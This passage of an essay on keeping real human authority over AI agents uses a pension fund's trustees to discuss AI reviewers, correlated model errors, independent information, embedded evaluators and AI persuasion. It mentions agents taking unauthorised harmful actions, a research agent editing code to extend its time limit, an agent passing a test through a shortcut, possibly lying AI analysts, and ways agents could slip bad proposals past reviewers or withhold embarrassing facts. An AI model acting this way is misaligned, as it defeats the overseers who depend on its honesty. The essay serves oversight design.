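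Nobody has shown that such rates would hold for pensions, though, and they vary even for code. In the earlier account, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had taken a harmful action that the user hadn't authorised. It usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised. A request to tidy up, for example, doesn't necessarily authorise permanent deletion. Anthropic says the classifier is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems, and in its August announcement it still advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves.

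AI reviewers can also rely too much on the systems they check. Lijo had one AI system check briefs that another had drafted from company filings. When he told the reviewer that the drafter made a tenth as many errors as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It then let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when he gave it the true error rate. Anthropic shows its reviewing classifier only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not the agent's explanations, to keep the agent from persuading it to approve.

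The trustees still have to know whether the reviewer is any good. They can't check 2,000 verdicts any more than they could check 2,000 decisions. A second AI reviewer could check the first, but somebody would then have to check the second, and so on.

The investigation of OpenAI's July 2026 incident shows how hard review can be. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The three investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long (a token averages about three quarters of a word). At 250 words a minute, a person would need roughly 50 hours, the trustees' entire week, to read a single million-token transcript.

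The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check. One overlooked a large amount of data, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. The AI analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that they had lied. But METR thought an investigation like this would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI.

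The regress can stop if the trustees measure the reviewer's error rate themselves, which doesn't require reading all its verdicts. They could have an outsider plant 60 bad decisions among those the reviewer checks. If it flagged 53 of them, the trustees would know that it catches about 88% of errors like those, give or take about 8 points.

They could also study a random sample of the decisions the reviewer passed, to look for errors that nobody thought to plant. Studying eight a week would take 10 hours. If they found nothing wrong all year, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.7% of the passed decisions were bad. That could still mean as many as 14 bad decisions a week, including the worst ones if the reviewer misses the same kinds of errors as the agents.

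It also matters who writes the reviewer's instructions. Trustees who write them can use the reviewer to apply their own standards to decisions they have no time to read, but if the developer writes them, the trustees see only what the developer thinks deserves their attention.

### Measuring time to review

An inspector could divide the trustees' hours by the number of decisions, but the agents could easily inflate the result by bundling decisions together. If they grouped the 2,000 decisions into 200 packages of ten, the trustees would have 15 minutes for each package but still only 90 seconds for each decision. Time logs can also mislead, because a trustee can leave a proposal open on her screen while she has lunch. The share of reviews with a written comment can mislead too, because a trustee can write "looks fine" without reading the proposal.

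The inspector should instead give a random sample of the same decisions to independent reviewers, record how long they need to reach a view they can defend, and compare this with the time the trustees had. If trustees tire, as Anthropic's testers seem to have done, agents that control the order of the queue could get a bad proposal approved by putting it after fifty harmless ones, so someone other than the agents should shuffle the queue.

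## Information that does not pass through the agents

The pension fund's trustees could have an effective veto and enough time to use it, yet depend on the agents' briefings for everything they know about most proposals. Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority shows how much control people lose when a subordinate knows more than they do.

### A boss who doesn't know the facts

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal has the right to decide and a subordinate looks for projects. At first neither can tell the projects apart, and some are so bad for the principal that choosing at random would be worse for her than doing nothing. Both then investigate. If the principal learns what the projects are worth, she picks the one she likes best. If only the subordinate learns this, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it. If neither learns anything, no project goes ahead.

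Suppose the trustees learn the facts 10% of the time and the agents 90% of the time, independently of each other. The trustees then decide in 10% of cases. The agents decide when they know the facts and the trustees don't, which happens in 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9). In the remaining 9%, nobody knows enough to act. The trustees have formal authority over every project, but the agents choose 89% of those that go ahead.

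The trustees are still right to approve. In the model, α measures how close the two sides' interests are. It is the share of the best possible gain that the principal can expect from the subordinate's favourite project. If α is 0.8, approving everything they can't judge gives the trustees 0.1 + 0.81 × 0.8, or about 75% of the best possible gain, while refusing it all gives them only 10%. Even if α were 0.2, approving would give them 26%.

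This result assumes that the subordinate's favourite is never harmful on average. If a bad toll road would cost the fund four times what a good one would earn, the trustees should approve the agents' toll roads blindly only if more than 80% of them are good. Aghion and Tirole add that an uninformed principal who faces harmful projects can still use her authority if she can verify what the subordinate tells her. She can refuse each project until he proves that it isn't harmful. The trustees could refuse any long investment until the agents produced the clause that lets the fund sell early, but the agents would still choose among the investments that passed.

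Better agents also give the trustees less reason to investigate. In the model, learning the facts is worth (1 − αe) times the best possible gain, where e is the probability that the subordinate knows them. With α at 0.8, that is 60% of the gain if the agents are informed half the time, but only 28% if they are informed 90% of the time. Trustees who respond sensibly will therefore know less as the agents improve.

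### Why some bosses know less than others

Aghion and Tirole use the model to explain what shifts real authority towards subordinates. One cause is overload, because a principal with more subordinates learns less about each one's work. Another is urgency. If a product will soon be obsolete, the principal loses much of the profit by waiting, so she checks briefly or not at all. Agents could exploit this by sending proposals an hour before the market closes. The trustees should be more suspicious of late proposals, because a subordinate gains from delay mainly when he expects to be overruled.

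A principal may also build a reputation for intervening only in important matters, to encourage her subordinates to take initiative. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping, because she knows enough to overrule them and chooses not to. An inspector would have to find out what she knew, since her approvals would look the same either way.

Having several superiors can help or hurt. If they share the gain from a good decision, each has less reason to investigate. Suppose a single trustee would learn the facts 10% of the time, but each of five trustees, relying on the others, would learn them only 2% of the time. The chance that at least one of the five knows the facts is still about 10%. It would be 41% if each learned them 10% of the time. Superiors who want different things have more reason to check for themselves, but the subordinate may be able to play them off against each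 other.

In this model, subordinates put less effort into finding projects when their boss is well informed, because they expect her to overrule them. *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration* (Orzach and Quist, 2024) shows that her knowledge can instead motivate them if it mostly leads her to reject ideas that would have been bad for both sides. The paper gives the example of Steve Jobs, who once asked for 50 versions of a cardboard box. His designers often said that his interventions motivated them. This loss of effort probably matters even less with AI agents, which don't obviously work less hard when someone checks on them.

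### Trigger, content and means of checking

In *Response to Consultation* (2026), the governance adviser Shankar Siva proposed a test to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The test is whether the trigger for human attention, the information the overseer receives and the power to interrupt are each independent of the AI system. The board's draft guidance gave the example of a person stepping in when an AI system reports low confidence in its output. Siva objects that "a system that is confidently wrong will not summon its own supervisor."

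The power to interrupt belongs with the veto, so the third part of independent information should be the means of checking what arrives. The trustees' information about a benefit ruling is fully independent if something other than the agents can prompt them to look at the ruling, they see the original evidence, and they can check it without the agents' help.

Each part can fail on its own. A bus driver may write directly to a trustee, who then reads the agents' summary of the case file. The trustee may have the original medical report but no doctor to ask about it. Or she may have both, but look only at the rulings that the agents mark as doubtful.

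### Five advisers who count as one and a half

The trustees might try to solve the problem by asking several AI systems for a second opinion. How much they learn depends on whether those systems make the same mistakes. If *n* advisers are equally accurate and the errors of each pair have a correlation of *r*, their average opinion is as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent advisers. With five advisers and a correlation of 0.6, this is 5/3.4, or about 1.5. If their errors were unrelated it would be 5, and if they always erred together it would be 1.

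Adding more advisers of the same kind barely helps. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that the effective number of advisers can never exceed 1/*r*, which is about 1.7 in this example. A sixth adviser of the same kind would raise it from 1.47 to 1.50. A sixth who was equally accurate but made errors unrelated to the others' would raise it to 2.47, provided the trustees gave that opinion enough weight.

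Measured correlations between language models' errors are in roughly this range. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted particular jobs. Errors were measured against human ratings, and those of two models from different companies typically had a correlation of about 0.65. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. The 60% figure is a rate of agreement, so it can't be used as *r* in the formula. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

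*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models. It also found that models acting as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, even after controlling for accuracy. One judge marked 71% of a smaller, related model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a stronger, unrelated model's. An AI adviser that reasons like the fund's agents might therefore be too lenient with them.

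More recent results are similar. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between models was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Models from the same developer were only slightly more alike than the rest, which suggests that buying models from several companies helps little. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones.

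Kohli estimates that comparable groups of people would count as four to six. But the correct answer in this study was whatever most of 100 people said, so an error that most people shared would not have been counted, and the human figure may be too high. These studies also mostly use questions with short answers, and models might make more varied mistakes about something like a toll road.

AI advisers can still help the trustees decide where to look. In Kohli's main test, the majority answer was right 91% of the time when the models all agreed, but 63% when they didn't. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84% of questions right, less than the best single model. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98% of the questions. The trustees would therefore do better to investigate disagreements than to follow the majority.

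### Inspections, rivals and complaints

A trustee can visit a building whose roof the agents say they have repaired, telephone a retired bus driver to ask whether his pension arrived, or get a list of the fund's investments directly from the bank that holds them. But inspectors can look in the wrong place. In the early 1960s, lenders accepted tanks of salad oil from the American trader Anthony De Angelis as security. Inspectors confirmed that the tanks contained oil, but many held mostly water with oil floating on top. A trustee also learns little about the future from inspection, since counting the cars on a toll road today doesn't establish how many will use it in ten years.

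A rival adviser with its own data and a reason to find fault can examine a forecast. Each year, the trustees could pay a firm that sells nothing to the agents' developer to argue against the ten largest proposals. If the firm got its traffic figures from the agents, it would repeat any errors in them.

Complaints provide independent information only if the agents don't receive, sort or answer them, and if people feel safe making them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. If that is true, the dismissals discouraged people from passing on information, whatever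 the reason for them.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Both companies have since let outsiders in, but on very different terms.

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for the work and that the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic also brought in six people from the nonprofit METR in October. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators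 place inside large banks, but conceded that the parallel was imperfect.

OpenAI announced agreements in November with four groups that study AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Altman had promised "employee-like access", but a safety researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that none of the four could see the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen these relationships. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the detailed terms for Apollo, which differ sharply from METR's terms at Anthropic.

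| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about whether models work against their developers and would be caught |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages them to share information as with a colleague | OpenAI approves whom Apollo may speak to; Apollo can ask for others |
| Withheld | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
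| Publication | No veto; METR can object publicly to excessive cuts | OpenAI may request cuts, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

METR's terms at Anthropic are much closer to independence than Apollo's at OpenAI, since METR's staff can follow up something they hear by chance. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, but it is allowed to report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom than METR. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, those in the lowest of three tiers carry out narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish.

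Access also doesn't guarantee that evaluators can check what they find. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the July attack on Hugging Face relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records. One of them said the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

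Even excellent evaluators would give the fund's trustees only part of the information they need. If evaluators reported that a model sometimes hides its mistakes, the trustees would have good reason to check the agents that run on it, but they still wouldn't know whether those agents had passed on the bus drivers' letters. A researcher quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) says it is very hard to ensure that test results are informative about a model outside the test settings.

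### Is any information fully independent?

A natural objection is that this criterion is impossible to meet, and that nobody would ever have had real authority if it required fully independent information. The bank that lists the fund's investments relies on its own staff and software, the doctor relies on a laboratory, and a trustee who visits a building relies on a surveyor to tell her whether the roof is sound. Trustees who had only human staff also depended on them for nearly everything.

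But the trustees only need sources that are unlikely to be wrong about the same things as the agents. The bank's software may well have faults, but those faults have little to do with whether the agents are hiding a loss. If the errors of two equally accurate sources have a correlation of 0.1, the two are still worth about 1.8 independent sources. The trustees also don't need a separate source for every fact. If they check 100 of the agents' statements a year against outside records, they can learn how far to trust the rest.

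The objection is stronger if the bank, the doctor and the surveyor all start using the same few AI models. The fund's information could then become less independent without the trustees or the agents changing anything. Siva makes a related point that financial institutions could all miss a fault at once if they relied on one model's own warnings. Trustees should therefore ask their outside sources which AI systems they use, and keep a few sources that work from original records.

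### Planted facts and copied errors

An agenda audit looks for matters that should have reached the trustees. A simpler way to test what the trustees are told is to plant a known fact where the agents will come across it. An auditor might arrange for a tenant to report a leaking roof, then record whether the trustees hear of it, how long that takes and how much the account has changed.

The auditor should plant both flattering and embarrassing facts about the agents. Suppose 28 of 30 flattering facts reach the trustees, but only 17 of 30 embarrassing ones do. The difference is 37 percentage points, give or take about 20, so carelessness alone is an unlikely explanation. The planted facts must look ordinary, or the agents may recognise them and pass them on while withholding real ones. The auditor must also withdraw the planted facts before anyone acts on them.

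The auditor could also withhold the agents' briefings from the trustees for a week and ask the trustees how much of the fund is in shares, or how many members have waited over 60 days for a ruling. If the trustees could find out only by asking the agents, they have no independent source for those facts.

Aghion and Tirole suggest that whom people court also indicates who has real authority. If firms that want the fund's business have stopped calling the trustees and now write their bids to appeal to the agents, they presumably think the agents decide.

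The easiest way to fake independence is to provide many channels that share one source. The trustees might get a weekly briefing, an online dashboard, a consultant's report and a set of accounts, all drawn from the agents' database. Because the four would agree, the trustees would feel more confident in figures that nobody had checked. In 2003 the auditors of Parmalat, an Italian dairy company, relied on a letter purportedly from Bank of America, which said that a subsidiary had €3.95 billion there. The letter was forged and the account didn't exist. The auditors had reportedly sent their request through Parmalat's own mail.

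Mapmakers have sometimes drawn streets that don't exist to help them recognise copies of their maps. An auditor could likewise enter a slightly wrong floor area for one building in the agents' database. If the same wrong figure appeared in the consultant's report and the accounts, the trustees would know that neither was an independent source for that building.

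## Choosing the ends while agents choose the means

Setting goals takes much less time and information than reviewing 2,000 decisions a week. The pension fund's trustees could decide what the fund should achieve, write it down, and let the agents work out how. Similarly, a passenger who tells a taxi driver where to go is in charge of the journey even if the driver chooses every turn.

### The case for choosing only the ends

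In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), the philosopher Thomas Christiano defended a similar division of labour for democracies, in which citizens choose society's aims and politicians, officials and experts find the means. In his chapter of *Deliberative Systems* (2012), he writes that citizens who choose the basic aims are "essentially in the driver's seat". Most people have no time to master economics or law, but they learn a lot about values and their own interests just by living. He adds in *Democracy, Participation, and Information* (2019) that nobody could pick out experts on society's aims in a way that everyone would accept.

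For Christiano, choosing aims includes choosing the trade-offs between them and setting limits on how the state may pursue them. Besides asking for high returns and safe pensions, the trustees would therefore have to say how much return they would give up for safety and which investments they would refuse whatever the return.

Christiano calls it "a very big if" whether officials will pursue the aims faithfully. One safeguard he describes is overlapping understanding. A politician may be unable to follow an economist, but a policy analyst who knows some economics and some politics can question the economist and explain the answers to the politician. An actuary might do this for the trustees. Another safeguard is solidarity. Members of a political party, for example, trust each other because they want the same things, but the trustees can't assume that the agents share their aims. By 2019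 Christiano thought his model was incomplete unless citizens could be reasonably confident that society was pursuing their aims. Citizens would then need some of the information that the division of labour was supposed to spare them.

In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes a form of government that depends less on the good faith of experts. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and people would bet on how high it would be with and without each proposed policy. Bets on a policy's effects would be cancelled if the policy didn't go ahead. A proposal would become law when the betting odds clearly implied that it would raise welfare. Hanson argues that experts in charge might serve themselves, whereas people who bet without knowing the subject lose money and eventually stop. As evidence, he says that betting markets have consistently predicted Hewlett-Packard's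 printer sales better than the company's official forecasts.

But welfare is harder to measure than printer sales, because representatives would have to decide what counts as welfare, including how much income a year of good health is worth. The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that values and beliefs separate so easily. Hanson himself has pointed out that representatives who wanted a particular road could put a large bonus for building it into the measure of welfare. The bettors would then have to approve the road, even though they were supposed to choose the means. A detailed enough instruction about ends also settles the means, so the trustees' authority depends on how much their instructions leave open.

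Armies have practised something similar since the 19th century. Under "mission command", which grew out of Prussian practice, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and lets them decide how. An order to hold a bridge may be useless by the time it arrives, but an officer who knows the purpose is to keep the enemy from crossing the river can respond when they try to cross somewhere else. Commanders still limit the means by fixing boundaries between units, restricting whom soldiers may attack and deciding how many troops each officer gets.

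Even then, a shared aim may not be enough. In August 1870 the Prussian general Karl von Steinmetz marched his army across the path of a neighbouring one, and some of his troops began an unplanned battle with the French at Spicheren. The Prussians won, but the battle upset their chief of staff's plan to trap the French army. Steinmetz had pursued the aim of beating the French, but he lost his command the next month.

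### What the means bring with them

Suppose the trustees tell the agents to cut the average wait for a ruling on ill-health retirement from 60 days to 30. The agents could hire more doctors, skip second medical opinions, or reject any claim whose paperwork is still missing after two weeks. Any of these might achieve the goal, but the last would penalise people too ill to chase their doctors for letters, and the trustees would surely object if they knew.

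They might also change their minds about the 30 days. The philosopher John Dewey thought that people should hold their aims provisionally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, he treated a judgment that something is worth having as a kind of hypothesis, which people test by acting on it and seeing whether they value the results, including the side effects. Trustees who learned what a 30-day wait required might settle for 45 days. If the agents choose the means and report only the average wait, the trustees never get the information that would have led them to revise the goal. This can happen even if the agents do nothing to influence what the trustees want.

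Critics reply that Dewey never refuted the distinction between what is good in itself and what is good as a means, and that he confused goals with plans. They may be right, but the argument about the trustees doesn't depend on whether they are. A trustee who thought prompt rulings were good in themselves would still need to know what must be given up to get them before deciding how prompt they should be.

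Christiano could answer that the trustees should have limited how the agents may shorten the wait, but the trustees would have had to foresee the problem. A board that cares about ten things has 45 pairs of them to trade off, and may not know how it would weigh most of those pairs until a real case comes up.

People also often state aims too vaguely for anyone to follow without making further choices about ends. In *Democratic Autonomy*, Henry Richardson (2002) argues that legislatures leave officials more than technical questions. For example, a US law of 1970 requires officials to set standards which ensure, "to the extent feasible", that no worker suffers material harm from toxic substances. The officials had to decide how expensive a protection could be and still count as feasible. In 1978 they cut the limit on benzene, which causes leukaemia, to a tenth of its former level. The Supreme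 Court struck down the new limit in 1980 because the officials hadn't shown that the old one left a significant risk. Deciding how much risk is significant isn't a purely technical question either.

*Is Bureaucracy Compatible with Democracy?* (2009) describes Richardson's worry that officials who make such choices have more power than the average citizen, perhaps without democratic justification. One remedy is for officials to consult people before choosing. Emerson (2015) argues that the Progressive thinkers who first advocated administrative government in the United States wanted officials to consult the affected public when settling important value questions. If the trustees told the agents to treat members fairly, the agents would have to decide whether a driver who misunderstood a form deserved a second chance. They could ask the trustees, but only if they recognised this as a question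 about fairness rather than office procedure.

### How much the goal settles

An inspector can estimate how much the trustees' choice of goal decides. Suppose the trustees choose between two goals, and the agents then choose one of three plans for achieving the chosen goal. The inspector wants to know how much of the fund the trustees could turn into cash within a month, which would matter a lot if many members retired at once.

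| Goal | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise long-term returns | 10% | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Protect members close to retirement | 20% | 60% | 100% | 60% |

The average of all six results is 55. Their variance, the average squared distance from that mean, is the sum of one part due to the choice of goal and another due to the choice of plan. The averages for the two goals are each 5 points from 55, so the choice of goal contributes 5², or 25. Within each goal, the three plans score 40 points below the goal's average, equal to it and 40 points above it, so the choice of plan contributes (40² + 0² + 40²)/3, or about 1,067. The total is about 1,092, of which the goal accounts for 2% and the plan for 98%.

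The agents in this example obey the trustees completely, but their choices mostly determine how much cash the fund could raise in a crisis. Changing the goal moves the average result by 10 points, whereas changing the plan can move the result by 80.

The calculation treats every goal and plan as equally likely, so adding far-fetched plans would exaggerate the agents' share. But the inspector must include realistic plans the agents could have chosen but didn't. If they always chose plan B, the fund's records would contain only results of 50 and 60, and the goal would appear to account for all the variation. The shares also depend on which outcome is measured. The choice of goal might account for most of the variation in the fund's returns and hardly any of the variation in its cash.

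More specific goals increase the trustees' share of the variance. If the trustees ask for higher returns with at least half the fund in assets that are slow to sell, the only possible results are 10 and 50. If they ask for protection with more than half the fund in assets that are ready to sell, the possible results are 60 and 100. The averages are now 30 and 80, so the goal contributes 625 to the variance and the plan contributes 400. This raises the goal's share from 2% to 61%.

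A constraint can give the trustees more control without much changing the shares of variation. Suppose they require at least half the fund to be ready to sell within a month, whichever goal they choose. The possible results are then 50 and 90 under one goal and 60 and 100 under the other. The goal still accounts for only 6% of the variation, but the agents can move the result by at most 40 points, and the trustees have ruled out the outcomes they feared. The inspector should therefore report both the shares and the range of results still open to the agents.

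### From goal to plan to execution

Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology laboratory that tests how well AI agents do ordinary research tasks. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, written for the research institute Data & Society, they argue that people who give an agent a goal delegate both action and discretion, the judgment about how to pursue that goal. The agent has to turn the goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and either step can go wrong. They call the difference between what people ask for and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap".

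In one task, the agent had to use data from videos to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light near them was on and when it was off. By the laboratory's standards, it should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the flies. Instead, it used a single fly with plenty of data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent would have passed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The researchers found the shortcut only by examining how the agent had worked.

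The same method would have given a wrong answer with a less typical fly. The fund's agents could similarly estimate the value of forty buildings by surveying one. Their estimates might be right for years, until that building lost value and the others didn't. Trustees who checked only the total would have no warning.

The laboratory's staff also debated how much method to put in their instructions. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made code. The project's supervisor worried that the maximal version could "smuggle a solution" into a test of the agent. That would spoil a test, but it would suit the trustees, because they would have chosen the method themselves. Their difficulty is that detailed instructions take time to write, and Passi and Singh warn that spelling out every important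 detail defeats the purpose of delegating.

### Approving a plan and approving its steps

As a compromise, the trustees could approve the plan but not every step. If they chose between plans A, B and C as well as between goals, they would determine all the variation in the table. If the way the agents carried out a plan could still move the result 5 points up or down, that would add 25 to the variance. The agents would then account for about 2% of the total variance instead of 98%. The trustees would gain much less if the agents showed them only one plan to accept or reject.

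A plan also leaves a lot undecided. If it has ten steps and the agents can carry out each in three ways, trustees who approve it have permitted 3¹⁰, or 59,049, different courses of action. Most of the differences will be trivial, but some will matter. In another of the laboratory's tasks, agents had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground. Some programming languages number items from 0 and others from 1, so an agent that moved data between them carelessly could attach every label to the wrong video frame. Reviewing the plan would not have revealed this error.

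Agents may also depart from their instructions partway through a task. Passi and Singh describe an agent for automating research that the company Sakana AI tested. When its experiments exceeded their time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

Approving each step would prevent some of these failures and give people a last chance to stop an irreversible action. But people who review steps one at a time can miss a pattern, as with the agent that had a decent reason for each meeting it declined but turned away mostly students. Programmers also reject plans much more often than single commands, which suggests that people review plans more carefully. It therefore makes sense for the trustees to approve the plan, require the agents to check with them before departing from it, and separately approve the few steps that nobody could reverse.

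### When choosing the ends is enough

The trustees can safely let the agents choose the means for some of the fund's business. For example, the trustees might ask for letters in large type that reach members by the first of the month at a certain price. They can see whether the letters arrive, they care about little else, and they can change printers if something goes wrong.

Choosing the ends is enough when people can measure the effects they care about, their constraints exclude every means they would object to, and they can reverse a bad result. Nobody can be sure that their constraints are complete. The printer might put a gambling company's advertisement in the envelopes because no trustee had thought to forbid it. But missing constraints matter less when the effects are visible and reversible. The trustees would soon hear about the advertisements, stop them and add a rule. Mateescu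 (2026) similarly argues in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* that people must be able to interrupt, revise and refuse, because agents can act consistently with their objectives and still produce outcomes that people find inappropriate in the wider circumstances.

The toll road meets none of these conditions. Its results will be slow to appear, and the fund may be unable to sell its stake for years. The trustees may not have considered that the road's operator could raise tolls for the bus company that employs many of the fund's members. For decisions like this, people have real authority only if they also choose the means.

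### Goals that rule nothing out

An inspector can measure the trustees' authority over ends by how much of the variation among possible plans their goals account for, and by how wide a range of plans those goals leave open. Outside advisers should list the possible plans, as in an agenda audit. The inspector can also check how often the agents refer a question back to the trustees because the instructions don't settle it.

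Mateescu also suggests looking for spending limits, task boundaries and procedures for referring decisions upwards. But a limit may have no effect. For example, a rule capping shares at 90% of the fund changes nothing if the agents would never have held more than 70%. The inspector could test each limit by removing it in a rehearsal and seeing whether the agents' plans change.

The easiest way to fake authority over ends is to adopt a goal so broad that anything the agents do would satisfy it. If the trustees told the agents to "act in the long-term interests of all members", the agents could report every year that they had done so, whether they had bought toll roads or held cash. Agents that draft the goals for the trustees to sign could keep their discretion by writing vaguely.

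To detect this, the inspector could privately ask the trustees to describe ten plans they would hate, mix these with ten they would welcome, and give all 20 to reviewers who have only the written goal. If the reviewers can't tell from the goal which plans to reject, the trustees decided very little by adopting it.

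## When AI shapes what the humans want

Suppose the pension fund's agents carry out every instruction the trustees give, offer every option they ask for and drop every policy they refuse. An investigator who changed the trustees' votes at random would find that the outcome always matched the vote. But if the agents' briefings determine what the trustees want, the agents also determine how the trustees actually vote, and so control the fund through them.

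This is the power over desires that Lukes described. Everyone gets their wishes partly from parents, teachers and newspapers, so an investigator looking for this power needs a way to tell the trustees' own wishes from those the agents have given them.

### When a wish is a person's own

Three hypothetical trustees have each come to want the fund to hold more shares. One took an evening course with a good teacher, who also made her study the best arguments against shares. Another has spent a year seeing an investment firm's daily advertisement of a smiling couple retiring to a yacht. The third trustee's adviser, who is usually right, recommends shares.

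The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that a desire is someone's own, roughly, if she wants to be moved by it. A drug addict who wishes his craving didn't move him fails this test, while one who is happy that it does passes. All three trustees could pass too, since the advertisement may have made its viewer proud to be a bold investor. Frankfurt accepted such results because he thought that how people come to identify with a desire doesn't affect whether they act on it freely. Even if he was right about freedom, an investigator still needs to know whether somebody else is steering the trustees.

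In 1976 Gerald Dworkin added a condition he called procedural independence. A person's endorsement of her desire counts only if it doesn't come from manipulation, deception or anything else that undermines her ability to reflect. The teacher passes this test because the course made the trustee better at reflecting. The advertisement fails if it worked by repetition alone, and the adviser passes unless his client has stopped thinking. These answers are sensible, but we can reach them only if we already know which influences undermine reflection.

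John Christman's 1991 test concerns how a desire developed. The trustee's desire isn't autonomous if she would have resisted that process had she paid attention to it, while reasoning at least minimally well and without deceiving herself. She would probably have resisted if she had noticed a picture of a yacht changing her investment policy. The adviser's client probably wouldn't mind how her wish arose, unless she learned that he earns commission on shares. The test can wrongly count a desire as not autonomous, because a trustee might have resisted the teacher too, as people rarely enjoy having a favourite belief taken apart. It can also miss manipulation, because she wouldn't resist an influence that also changed what she objects to.

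In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster examined adaptive preferences, which people form by unconsciously ceasing to want what they can't have. The fox in the fable can't reach the grapes, so he decides they are sour. Elster thought that a desire can't have arisen in this way if the person is free to act otherwise. That freedom doesn't rule out influence by the advertisement, which took no options away. The adviser's client, however, could have an adaptive preference if the adviser never mentions bonds and the client has stopped wanting them. Similarly, trustees who see only three of 20 possible policies may come to dislike the other 17. An investigator could restore the missing policies to the list and see whether the trustees start to want them again.

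Under Frankfurt's account, unlike the other three, the trustee's present attitude could settle the matter. The others require the investigator to find out how she came to have her wish, or what she would want if her options changed.

### Persuasion, manipulation and reliance

Persuasion gives people reasons they can reject, so a bad argument should persuade less than a good one. Manipulation works whether or not the reasons are any good. For example, the agents might mention a recent loss whenever they discuss cash, until the trustees feel uneasy at the word. Reliance needn't change what people want. A driver who follows a navigation app turn by turn still wants to get home, but has let the app choose the route.

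A briefing can do all three at once, and it may be hard to tell persuasion from manipulation even when the briefing contains only factual claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments by researchers at Oxford, the UK's AI Security Institute and two other universities. In three of them, people in an online study rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, then rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

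Compared with the control group, ordinary people shifted opinions by 4.7 points and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. Debaters who then spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying its replies shifted them by 9.7 points, and the AI by about 14. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and lost its advantage over the debaters who had practised against it.

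Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, though the researchers didn't vary accuracy at random, so this doesn't prove that false claims work equally well. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. These results suggest that people can respond sensibly to what looks like evidence and still end up wanting whatever its author chose. Trustees who get all their facts from the agents' briefings would be in that position.

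The study also offers some evidence that such influence is temporary. When the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the remaining experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a control group, the AI increased the average donation by about 21p and professional fundraisers by about 7p, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

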